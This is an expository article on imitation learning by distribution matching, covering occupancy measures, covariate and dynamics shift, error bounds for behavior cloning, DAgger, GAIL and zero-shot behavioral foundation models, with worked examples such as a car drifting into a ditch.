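# Imitation learning by distribution matching, and zero-shot agents that take instructions

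## What distribution matching is, and the two ways of using it

Imitation learning is machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts, such as the controller of a robot or a car) learns a task from recordings of someone who already does it well. Distribution matching is one family of imitation learning methods. These methods compare how much time the agent and the demonstrator spend in different situations, and change the agent until the two match. The older and simpler approach is to copy the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The main argument for distribution matching is that, with copying, small mistakes lead the agent into situations that nobody recorded.

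### States, actions, rewards and demonstrations

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in a *state* (for a car, its position, heading and speed) and takes an *action* (such as turning the wheel or braking). The environment then moves to a new state, often partly at random. The environment's *dynamics* are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s and is usually a neural network.

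A *reward* is a number that scores a state or an action. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing.

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so someone has to write down the reward first. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng gave driving as an example of a task where this is hard, because nobody can easily state how a driver should trade one aim against another. Using a *demonstration* avoids this difficulty. A demonstration is a recording of the states that a competent demonstrator (a person or another program) passed through, usually with the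 actions taken.

### Copying the action, or working out the aim

*Behavior cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded state. It needs no reward and no practice in the environment. An early success was ALVINN, a small network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes how a person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned to map a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels to the person's steering direction. The network then drove the van by itself at up to 20 miles per hour. More recently, Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, name behavior cloning and imitation learning as the main basis of modern large-scale robot control.

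Pomerleau also saw that a network driving by itself will sometimes stray to the edge of the road, and that the recordings never show how to get back because human drivers keep to the middle. He therefore made 14 extra copies of every image, shifted by up to 1.25 meters and rotated by up to 6 degrees, and gave each a steering direction that would bring the van back. This worked because he could use geometry to work out both the view from the wrong position and the right correction, which is possible in few other tasks.

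*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behavior would be the best possible, then trains a policy on that reward. Many different rewards can explain the same behavior, so the method needs a further principle for choosing among them. It is also often slow, because many versions run a full round of reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) proved in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that if nothing penalizes or restricts the choice of reward, the resulting policy visits states and takes actions in exactly the same proportions as the demonstrator. This suggests training a policy to match those proportions directly, without first finding a reward.

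### The occupancy measure

The name for these proportions is the *occupancy measure*. For a policy π it gives each state s the share

$$\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

where the last term is the probability that an agent following π is in state s at step t. The sum adds up these probabilities with the discount weights, and the factor (1−γ) scales the shares so that they total 1. Multiplying by the policy gives the version for state-action pairs, ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_π(s)π(a|s). Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of the field, use this normalized form. Ho and Ermon leave the factor out, so their shares total 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at a discount of 0.99. The choice changes no conclusion, though anyone comparing numbers across papers has to watch for it.

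Expected return turns out to be a sum of rewards weighted by occupancy. The expected reward at step t is a sum over states and actions of the probability of each pair times its reward. Discounting these sums, adding them over all steps and collecting the terms that belong to the same pair gives

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

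The right-hand side depends on the policy only through its occupancy, so two policies with the same state-action occupancy earn the same return under every reward, including the demonstrator's unstated one. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the returns of two policies differ by at most 1/(1−γ) times the *total variation distance* between their occupancies, which is the largest difference in the share they give to any set of state-action pairs. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) and *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) both trace how differences in policy lead to differences in occupancy, and then to differences in return.

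The policy can also be recovered from the occupancy by dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of each action there. Ho and Ermon rely on an earlier theorem that each valid state-action occupancy belongs to exactly one policy. An occupancy is valid only if the dynamics allow it, and they rule out most ways of dividing up the time. Each state's share must equal (1−γ) times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the share that flows in from all states, including itself. This is called the Bellman flow constraint.

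Distribution matching aims to find the available policy π that minimizes gap(ρ_π, ρ_E), where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancies of the policy and the demonstrator, and gap is some measure of the difference between two distributions.

### A car, a road and a ditch

Suppose an environment has two states, road and ditch, and the car starts on the road. The demonstrator never leaves the road, so the demonstrator's occupancy of the road is 100%. A learner has copied the demonstrator well, but at each step on the road it has a 1% chance of drifting into the ditch, and it cannot get out.

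The probability that the learner is still on the road after t steps is 0.99^t. With a discount factor that also happens to be 0.99, its occupancy of the road is

$$\rho_\pi(\text{road}) = 0.01\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(0.99\times 0.99)^t = \frac{0.01}{1-0.9801} = \frac{0.01}{0.0199}\approx 0.50.$$

The learner spends half of its discounted time in the ditch. If each step on the road earns a reward of 1 and each step in the ditch earns 0, the demonstrator's return is 100 and the learner's is about 50. Yet the learner would steer correctly 99% of the time when tested on fresh recordings of the demonstrator. The test cannot detect the problem because the demonstrator never left the road, so the recordings contain no states in the ditch.

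More accurate copying helps. Lowering the drift probability to 0.1% raises the road's share to 91%, but reaching 99% requires a probability of 0.01%, or one mistake in 10,000 steps. The discount factor matters just as much, because it determines how long a mistake keeps counting. At γ = 0.9, the road's share would be 92% even for the original learner, with its 1% error.

The example is harsh because the car can never leave the ditch. Suppose it could climb out with probability 10% at each step. The flow constraint for the road then becomes ρ = 0.01 + 0.99 × [0.99ρ + 0.1(1−ρ)], and its solution is again about 92%, even though the car drifts off just as often as before. In this example, the ability to recover helps as much as a large gain in accuracy, and Pomerleau's shifted images taught his network to recover.

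### Covariate shift and dynamics shift

The learner in the example suffers from *covariate shift*. Its own errors can take it to states that the demonstrations do not cover, where it is more likely to make another error. Supervised learning assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that control tasks break this assumption, because a policy's later inputs depend on its actions.

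A policy's mistakes can also feed back directly through its inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns when to brake and takes its own previous action as an input. In the recordings, a driver who is braking nearly always brakes at the next step too, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, and the policy learns to rely on it. In use, if the car brakes once by mistake, that input leads it to keep braking. Covariate shift is still an open subject thirty-odd years after ALVINN. Park and Levine suggest it as a possible reason why cloned policies often improve as they overfit their data, since a policy that sticks closely to recorded motions may stray less, but they leave the quantitative test of this to later work.

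*Dynamics shift* instead happens because the environment responds to actions differently in use than it did in training. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) lists changes in friction, actuation and sensor noise as typical sources. If a perfect copy of the demonstrator drives the same road after a frost, and the ice sends the car into the ditch with probability 1% per step, the same calculation as before gives the car 50% occupancy of the road, even though the policy has made no mistakes when judged against the recordings.

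We can't tell from the occupancy alone which of the two has happened. One way to find out is to have the demonstrator drive again on the road where the learner failed. If the road is dry, the demonstrator stays on it, and the fault lies in the learner's copying. If the road is icy, a demonstrator who drove exactly as in the recordings would end up in the ditch as often as the learner does, and more recordings from dry days would not help.

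Agrawal and colleagues prove that if a change in dynamics moves the distribution of next states by at most ε′ in total variation for every state and action, then the state occupancy of a fixed policy moves by at most γε′/(1−γ). At a discount of 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99, which is why a change in friction too slight to notice in one step can greatly change the state occupancy over a long run. For the icy road, the bound allows a move of up to 0.99, and the actual move is about half of that.

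The demonstrator and learner may also have different dynamics from the start. Burnwal and colleagues note that mechanical faults, a falling battery charge or a heavier load can give two robots of the same make different dynamics. In their example, a robot with a low speed limit has to imitate a fast one. No policy lets the slow robot reproduce the fast one's trajectory, so it can only aim for the closest possible match.

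Some failures fit neither term. Pomerleau trained one ALVINN network on a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch along its right side, and the network learned to steer largely by the ditch. When he tested it in the opposite direction, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from side to side. The network was in an unfamiliar situation because Pomerleau had chosen a route that was not in its training, not because of its own earlier errors or a change in how the van responded to steering.

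### Training for one task, or pretraining for many

The direct way to use distribution matching is to train a new policy for each task against demonstrations of that task. The demonstrations supply samples of ρ_E. When the dynamics are unknown, we can't calculate ρ_π and, as Ross and colleagues note, can only sample it by running the policy. Training therefore alternates between running the current policy, in the real environment or in a simulator, and adjusting it to bring its visits closer to the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses a classifier to compare the two.

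Distribution matching needs few demonstrations but many trials in the environment. Ho and Ermon used small sets of trajectories, each with about 50 state-action pairs, but their method needed about as much practice in the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward. The designer does not have to write a reward, but the agent still learns by trial and error. A good simulator makes this much practice feasible. Spencer and colleagues argue that it can also replace further questions to the demonstrator, as long as the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every state that the learner will visit. Some variants learn from stored data and need no new trials, but they all still need a separate training run for each task.

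The other way does most of the work before anyone has specified a task. Developers first collect unlabeled experience: records of a state, an action and the next state, with no reward or stated goal. An exploration program that only seeks novelty can produce these records. The agent learns from them a large family of policies, each with its own task vector z, and a summary of where each policy leads (its successor measure). The result is a behavioral foundation model. Given a demonstration, the system looks for the z whose policy comes closest to it in occupancy. The aim is the same as in the first way, but the system searches only over a short vector, keeps the pretrained networks fixed and needs no practice in the environment. The demonstration can also be synthetic. *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) generates a video of what a sentence describes and uses the frames as the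 demonstration.

This route requires experience for pretraining. Sikchi and colleagues collected 5 million transitions for each of three simulated bodies and 12 million for a fourth. Their system then produces a policy about 25 seconds after it receives an instruction, while GenRL, an earlier system that trains a new policy for every instruction, takes three to five hours on a GPU. However, the match can be no better than the best policy in the pretrained family, and that family is unlikely to include a behavior far from anything in the collected experience. Agrawal and colleagues add that these models assume the same dynamics in use as in pretraining, so the icy road is a problem for them as well.

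Which way is more efficient depends mostly on how many tasks there will be. At the rates Sikchi and colleagues report, a hundred instructions would take GenRL 300 to 500 GPU-hours and RLZero about 42 minutes, plus the pretraining. For a single task with a few good demonstrations and a fast simulator, there is little reason to gather millions of transitions first.

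## Deciding between copying actions and matching visited states

Most distribution matching needs trials, which are worth running when a cloned policy would perform much worse than the demonstrator. Theorists have worked out a good deal about when that happens. Their results cover tasks of T steps, without discounting, and bound the *shortfall*, which is the demonstrator's expected return minus the learner's. Unless stated otherwise, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the shortfall cannot exceed T.

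### How the shortfall grows with the length of the task

The classic bound comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le T^2\varepsilon,$$

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. There are T steps at which the first mistake can happen, each with a probability of about ε, and a mistake can cost all the reward that remains, which is up to T. The bound assumes nothing about how the policy behaves after a mistake. The ditch example follows the same pattern. With a 1% chance of drifting at each step and no way out, the car spends an average of 0.44 steps in the ditch on a 10-step drive and 1.79 steps on a 20-step drive, so doubling the length makes the shortfall about four times as large.

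This bound takes ε as given, but someone planning a project mainly controls the number of demonstrations, N. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) bounds the shortfall in terms of N for tasks with a finite number of states |S|, where the policy may choose a different action for the same state at each time step. If the demonstrator is deterministic (always takes the same action in the same state at the same step), cloning has an expected shortfall of at most |S|T²/N, up to a constant factor. No other method that works from recordings alone can improve on this in the worst case, because in an unrecorded state the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where each action leads. A task four times as long can therefore need sixteen times as many demonstrations for the same shortfall.

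Rajaraman and colleagues also noticed that cloning needs only one demonstration to perfectly solve the example Ross and Bagnell had used to show that their bound was tight. The example shows how much a policy with a given error rate can lose, but not how many demonstrations it takes to lower the error rate.

Knowing the dynamics does help in the worst case. For deterministic demonstrators, the same paper proposes MIMIC-MD, which copies the demonstrator in every state that appears in the recordings. In other states, it chooses actions that make the learner's state visits match the demonstrator's as closely as possible. This lowers the bound to |S|T^1.5/N. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) then proved that no method can beat T^1.5/N in general when there are at least three states. The improvement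 is a factor of √T, so for a 100-step task, the learner might need a tenth as many demonstrations if the constants are similar. An agent that practices in the environment has to learn the dynamics by trial, so it cannot do better than this in the worst case.

### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation), which gets the missing information from the demonstrator by asking for the right action in states the learner reaches through its own errors. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then runs in the environment, and the demonstrator names the action they would have taken in each state it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. It finally keeps the policy that did best in validation.

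With enough rounds, the shortfall is at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states collected over all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A task is *recoverable* if u is small. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to T²ε. The bound is therefore consistent with another result from Rajaraman and colleagues, who showed that letting the learner question the demonstrator during N episodes does not improve the worst case. DAgger helps when mistakes are recoverable, but Spencer and colleagues point out that a human demonstrator has to supply quick control decisions without being in control of the machine, which is difficult and often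 impractical.

### Recovering from the ditch

The car that could never leave the ditch spent 49.7% of its discounted time there, and a 10% chance of climbing out at each step cut that to about 8%. With a 50% chance, the flow constraint for the road's share ρ becomes

$$\rho = 0.01 + 0.99\,[0.99\rho + 0.5(1-\rho)], \qquad \rho = \frac{0.505}{0.5149}\approx 0.981.$$

The ditch's share falls to 1.9%. On an undiscounted 100-step drive, the average time in the ditch falls from 36.6 steps to 1.9. Each slip now loses two steps on average, so u is about 2 however long the drive is, and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T.

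These figures assume that the learner can return to the road, but recoverability only means that the demonstrator could. A cloned policy has no data on how to do it, because the demonstrator never entered the ditch, so the network has to extrapolate from road images. It may spin the wheels until the drive ends, in which case the shortfall still grows with T².

A learner that practices in the environment can learn to get back to the road without anyone recording or explaining a recovery. Distribution matching penalizes time in the ditch because the demonstrator spends none there. As the learner tries different actions, the ones that lead back to the road bring its occupancy closer to the demonstrator's, so training makes them more likely. If the ditch has no exit, practice can still teach the car to drift less often, but it cannot make each slip less harmful.

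### Three regimes of difficulty

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation tasks into three regimes, based on whether the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and whether the demonstrator visits all the states the learner will reach.

In the *easy* regime, the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, so enough data brings ε down to zero and cloning is sufficient. Spencer and colleagues found that the usual simulated benchmarks fall in this regime. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, where the demonstrator scored 5,496. On HalfCheetah, a running task, cloning scored 4,605 and the demonstrator 4,487. Cloning did less well on Ant, a four-legged body, where it scored 3,353 and the demonstrator 4,186, though both scores varied widely. Ho and Ermon had reported weaker results for cloning, but Spencer and colleagues got reasonable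 ones when they repeated such experiments with better optimization and different networks. Beating a poorly trained clone on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a method solves covariate shift.

In the *Goldilocks* regime, the learner cannot copy the demonstrator exactly, perhaps because its network is too small, but the demonstrator visits every relevant state at least occasionally. The learner then visits any state at most C times as often as the demonstrator does, for some finite density ratio C, and cloning has a shortfall of at most CuTε. Suppose the demonstrator spends 1% of its time in the ditch, while a clone that copies the recoveries badly spends 50% of its time there. C is then at least 50. With a simulator, the learner can estimate the density ratio and give the few recordings from the ditch correspondingly more weight in training. This removes C from the bound, apart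 from a term for errors in the estimate.

In the *hard* regime, the learner cannot copy the demonstrator exactly, and the demonstrator never visits some of the states the learner reaches, so the density ratio is infinite. The original ditch example belongs here if the learner cannot get rid of its 1% drift. Spencer and colleagues conclude that such tasks require querying the demonstrator repeatedly, which seems to rule out a car finding its own way out of the ditch.

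The conclusion applies to methods that need a recorded action to copy. The paper by Spencer and colleagues also analyzes FAIL, an earlier method that trains the learner to match the demonstrator's distribution of next states. FAIL doesn't need a limit on the density ratio, but it does need *one-step recoverability*: from any distribution of states, some policy can bring the learner close to the demonstrator's distribution in a single step. The paper calls this a very strong requirement in many cases. Even the ditch with a 50% chance of escape fails to meet it, although a learner that knows the way out still has a shortfall proportional to T. State matching therefore depends more on whether the learner can recover than on whether the demonstrations include a recovery.

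### When cloning does not get worse with length

The quadratic bound is less discouraging than it looks for policies that use the same network at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed cloning with *log loss*, which adds up −log π(a|s) over all recorded steps and so penalizes the policy for giving low probability to the demonstrator's actions. It is also the usual loss for training language models. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic and its policy is one of |Π| candidates, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1−δ, the shortfall is then at most

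$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The formula does not include the task length T. If a task gives a single reward of 1 for finishing, so that R = 1, and the set of candidates stays the same, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a shorter one. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T, and the shortfall grows linearly with T instead of quadratically.

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a run. They have the same history until their first disagreement, so this probability is the same whichever one chooses the actions. An error estimate from the demonstrator's recordings therefore also applies to the learner's runs without another factor of T, and the shortfall is at most R times the probability of any disagreement.

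Longer recordings also make small, steady errors easier to detect. A policy that gives the demonstrator's action 99% probability at each step has a log loss of about 0.01 per step, which adds up to about 1 over a 100-step demonstration and 10 over a 1,000-step one. A policy that gives those actions 100% probability has a loss of zero. Longer tasks allow more mistakes, but each recording is also stronger evidence against a policy that makes them.

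Foster and colleagues prove that this linear growth is the best possible in general when every step can earn a reward. Their lower bound holds even if the task is recoverable and the learner knows the dynamics and can question the demonstrator. Under these assumptions, neither DAgger nor distribution matching can do better than cloning across all tasks, although either may do better on particular ones. In one of their examples, the first move is complicated and random, but the second move can easily correct it. Cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the first move, while DAgger needs only a few episodes because it can learn the correction instead.

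The assumptions matter in practice. If the policy has separate parameters for each time step, log|Π| grows with T and the quadratic growth returns, consistent with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues. If no candidate policy matches the demonstrator exactly, the remaining error may be multiplied by RT again, depending on how one measures it. A demonstrator who sometimes chooses differently in the same state, as people do, is harder to learn from. The bound then shrinks with the square root of N, and the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with T² in tasks with rewards at every step.

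Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same type of network as the demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy. They rescaled the rewards so that longer runs did not count for more. The learner's shortfall relative to the demonstrator did not grow noticeably with run length on Walker2d or the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow in a task where the learner had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex policy.

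### Why continuous actions can be much worse

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a far more pessimistic result for continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Its tasks have smooth, deterministic dynamics and demonstrators. They are also stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the demonstrator's control and with no control at all. Yet any method that learns only from the recordings and returns a smooth policy can have a shortfall of at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the demonstrator's states, where T is the number of steps. This bound holds up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

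A simpler example from the same paper shows how this can happen. Let x be the distance from the center of the road, and let it change according to

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.1\,x_t + a_t,$$

where a is the action and the learner does not know which sign is correct. Every recording stays at x = 0, where the two cases look the same. Close to the center, a smooth policy behaves approximately like a = kx, so each step multiplies the error by either k + 1.1 or k − 1.1. Whatever value k has, at least one of these is 1.1 or more in size. In the wrong case, an error of 1 millimeter grows to about 14 meters after 100 steps.

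This example is unstable without control. In the full construction, both candidate systems are stable without control, but the copied policy destabilizes one of them. The demonstrations all lie along one direction, in which the two systems look identical. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrator well in that direction makes errors grow in another direction for at least one system.

The theorem covers every method that learns without new trials, including inverse reinforcement learning and distribution matching from stored data. It does not apply to a learner that can practice, because in the simple example one push away from the center is enough to find the correct sign. A learner that knows the dynamics could also restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

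Foster and colleagues' theorem remains true in these tasks, but it gives no useful guarantee because it relies on the learner choosing exactly the same action as the demonstrator most of the time. That is a reasonable aim when the choices are "left" and "right", but a predicted steering angle of 3.01 degrees is a mismatch if the demonstrator chose 3.00. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the average size of such errors can shrink in proportion to 1/N while the probability of a mismatch in each run stays at 100%. The bound on the shortfall is then no smaller than the total reward available. Rounding the angles to a fixed set of values does not solve the problem, since the rounding errors can grow exponentially too.

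The results on Walker2d, which has continuous actions, are also consistent with the exponential bound, because Simchowitz and colleagues prove only that errors grow exponentially on some tasks, and Walker2d need not be one of them. For a new robot, it is useful to check whether the demonstrations show how the robot responds to small deviations.

Several common techniques avoid the worst case. In *action chunking*, the policy predicts several actions and carries them out without checking the state in between. A *diffusion policy* produces an action by removing noise from a random starting point, and it can divide its probability among several distinct actions. Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on their hard system and found that they did better than cloning with squared error, and that chunking avoided exponential growth in error. The policy cloned with squared error got worse in use even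 as its error on held-out recordings kept falling. Random actions beat all of the learned policies because this system settles by itself.

Better recordings can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations spread out enough around the usual path and the demonstrator's control keeps the system stable. Adding noise during data collection can produce that spread, much as Pomerleau's shifted images did. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops this remedy and action chunking further. If a system is unstable without control, recordings that stay close to the usual path may not be enough for any method. In slides about the work, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, the same researchers remark that unstable systems are a real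 concern in aeronautics and less so in robotic manipulation.

### Choosing a method

Cloning takes little enough effort to try first, but its error on held-out recordings is a poor basis for deciding whether to stop there. Developers need to run the cloned policy, in a simulator or under supervision, to see whether it reaches unfamiliar states and recovers from them. The bounds leave out too many constants to determine how many demonstrations are enough, so "many" in the table means that adding more no longer improves the cloned policy's return. The recommendations also assume that the dynamics stay the same, because even a modest change can make cloning's guarantees worthless, as Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) note in *Learning When to Stop*, a paper on learners that may abstain.

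| Access to the environment | Demonstrations | Recoverable? | Type of action | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Many | Either | Discrete | Cloning with log loss |
| Recordings only | Many | Yes | Continuous | Cloning with action chunks or a diffusion policy, preferably on demonstrations with some added noise |
| Recordings only | Few | Either | Either | More demonstrations, or a simulator, before relying on the policy |
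| Trials, with a demonstrator who can answer questions | Few | Yes | Either | DAgger |
| Simulator or cheap trials | Many | Either | Either | Cloning first, then matching if the policy strays and does not return |
| Simulator or cheap trials | Few | Yes | Either | Distribution matching, so that the agent can learn to recover |
| Simulator or cheap trials | Few | No | Either | Distribution matching in a simulator, to make the first mistake rarer |

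## Choosing what to match and how to measure the gap

Before training starts, the designer of a distribution-matching method has to decide what to compare (state-action pairs, transitions between states, or states alone) and how to express the difference between the two distributions as a single number. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward and then trains a policy on it. Ho and Ermon proved that this produces the same policy as distribution matching, and that the penalty on rewards in inverse reinforcement learning acts as a measure of the gap.

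### Why both routes give the same policy

Ho and Ermon use a cost c(s,a), which is a reward with its sign reversed. Their version of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the cost that solves

$$\max_c\; -\psi(c) + \min_\pi\big(-H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c].$$

Here E_π[c] is the expected discounted total cost of policy π. The *causal entropy* H(π) is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s), which is larger when the policy chooses actions more randomly. The function ψ is a convex penalty on costs. The solution gives the demonstrator a low expected cost and other policies a higher one. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy that minimizes −H(π) + E_π[c] under this cost.

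The proof starts by replacing policies with occupancies, leaving out the factor (1−γ) so that the total cost is the sum of ρ(s,a)c(s,a). Each valid occupancy belongs to exactly one policy, so the entropy can also be written as a function of ρ. Both stages then work on the same expression:

$$L(\rho,c) = -H(\rho) - \psi(c) + \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\big[\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big].$$

Inverse reinforcement learning finds the c that maximizes the minimum of L over ρ. Reinforcement learning then holds that c fixed and finds the ρ that minimizes L.

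The next step swaps the order of the two searches. The Bellman flow constraints are linear, so any mixture of valid occupancies is also valid. L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and under these conditions a minimax theorem says that maximizing over c first or minimizing over ρ first gives the same value. We can therefore fix ρ and maximize over c. The entropy does not depend on c, which leaves

$$\psi^*(\rho-\rho_E) = \max_c \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\big[\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big] - \psi(c).$$

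This is the *convex conjugate* of ψ. Finally, the entropy is strictly concave, so only one occupancy minimizes L at the learned cost, and both orders must arrive at it. The result is Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2: inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning returns

$$\arg\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E).$$

This is a matching problem in which ψ* measures the gap.

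The cost's role is clearest when ψ is constant. If the occupancies differ anywhere, some cost can make the sum as large as we like, so the only acceptable solution is ρ = ρ_E. The problem is then to maximize entropy subject to one equality constraint for each state-action pair, and c(s,a) is the *dual variable* (Lagrange multiplier) of that constraint. If the learner spends half its time in the ditch and the demonstrator spends none, the cost of the ditch rises until the learner stays out.

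### Why the match has to be approximate

Exact matching assumes that we know ρ_E, but we only have a few recordings. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, so we estimate their occupancy as zero. A learner that matched this estimate exactly would never visit those pairs, even when the demonstrator would have visited them in a longer recording. Exact matching would also impose one constraint per pair, which is far too many to solve when the policy is a neural network.

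Ho and Ermon therefore choose ψ so that ψ* grows smoothly with the mismatch. One way is to restrict costs to weighted sums of a few chosen features, with a limit on the size of the weights. With the limit that Abbeel and Ng used, ψ* becomes the distance between the two policies' average features. Matching these averages needs less data, but it can miss large differences. If speed is the only feature, a car that holds 30 miles per hour matches one that spends equal time at 10 and 50. In Ho and Ermon's tests on the four-legged Ant, feature matching did worse than choosing actions at random.

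Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, allows any cost that is negative everywhere, but heavily penalizes costs close to zero on the demonstrator's state-action pairs. The conjugate of this penalty is, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, defined later in this section. Ho and Ermon set the weight of the entropy term to zero on every task except Reacher, a simulated arm, so in most of their experiments GAIL minimized only the divergence.

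### State-action pairs, transitions or states

Matching state-action pairs gives the strongest guarantee, since the state-action occupancy determines the policy and its return under every reward. But it requires recorded actions, which a video of a person does not contain.

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, match transitions instead. They define the occupancy of a pair of successive states as

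$$\rho_\pi(s,s') = \rho_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

and prove a version of Ho and Ermon's result for costs that depend on s and s′. The match no longer determines the policy. As *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) points out, two actions with the same distribution of next states look identical to such a method. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator. It becomes a problem if the actions themselves matter, for example because one motor command uses more energy than another. If each transition can come from only one action, matching transitions is as good as matching state-action pairs.

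Matching states alone also loses the order of events. Suppose each agent starts at a uniformly random position on a ring of 12 positions, and the demonstrator always moves one position clockwise. The demonstrator is equally likely to be anywhere at every step, so each position has an occupancy of 1/12. An agent that always moves counterclockwise has the same state occupancy, and so does one that never moves. But neither makes the same transitions as the demonstrator, which goes from position 3 to position 4 but never from 4 to 3. If each clockwise step earns a reward of 1, then at a discount of 0.99 the demonstrator's return is 100 and the return of either imitator is zero.

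Fixing the starting position hardly helps. The discount then gives slightly more weight to the positions the agent reaches first, but the state occupancies of the clockwise and counterclockwise agents still differ by only 2.5% in total variation. Torabi and colleagues make the same objection to earlier work, saying that matching states may fail in cyclic tasks. Adding velocity to the state solves the problem on the ring, because clockwise and counterclockwise motion then count as different states.

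State matching is still useful when the demonstrator and the imitator have different dynamics, as with the slow robot that imitates a fast one. Burnwal and colleagues note that methods for such cases usually aim for similar state occupancies. RLZero also matches states, because its imagined video contains no actions.

In *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations*, Sun and Ma (2019) match states when some of the recorded actions are missing. They justify this as an approximation for tasks in which the reward depends mainly on states, such as body positions and velocities in walking. Their method also gives the policy an extra reward based on the demonstrator's actions where the recordings include them.

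The target doesn't have to come from a demonstrator. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) generated target distributions with a short program and trained a simulated arm to match them. The arm learned to trace a wave on an imaginary cylinder. It also learned to push an object, but far less well than reinforcement learning can with the task's own reward.

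### Matching the distribution of returns

Perfectly matching the demonstrator's distribution of state-action pairs guarantees the same average return, but not the same distribution of returns. Suppose a task has two steps, and at each step the action "risk" gives a reward of 1 and "safe" gives 0. The demonstrator flips a coin once to choose an action and repeats it, so the return is 0 or 2 with equal probability. A learner that flips a new coin at each step has the same state-action distribution and the same average return of 1, but half of its runs return 1, which never happens with the demonstrator.

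Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, propose matching the whole distribution of returns, so that the learner also copies the demonstrator's attitude to risk. The learner then needs some memory of what has happened. They construct a three-step task in which every policy that depends only on the current state and step number has a return distribution at least 0.5 from the demonstrator's in Wasserstein distance. They therefore add the reward collected so far to the state, rounding each reward to a multiple of θ to keep the number of states manageable. Over T steps, this rounding adds an error of at most Tθ in Wasserstein distance.

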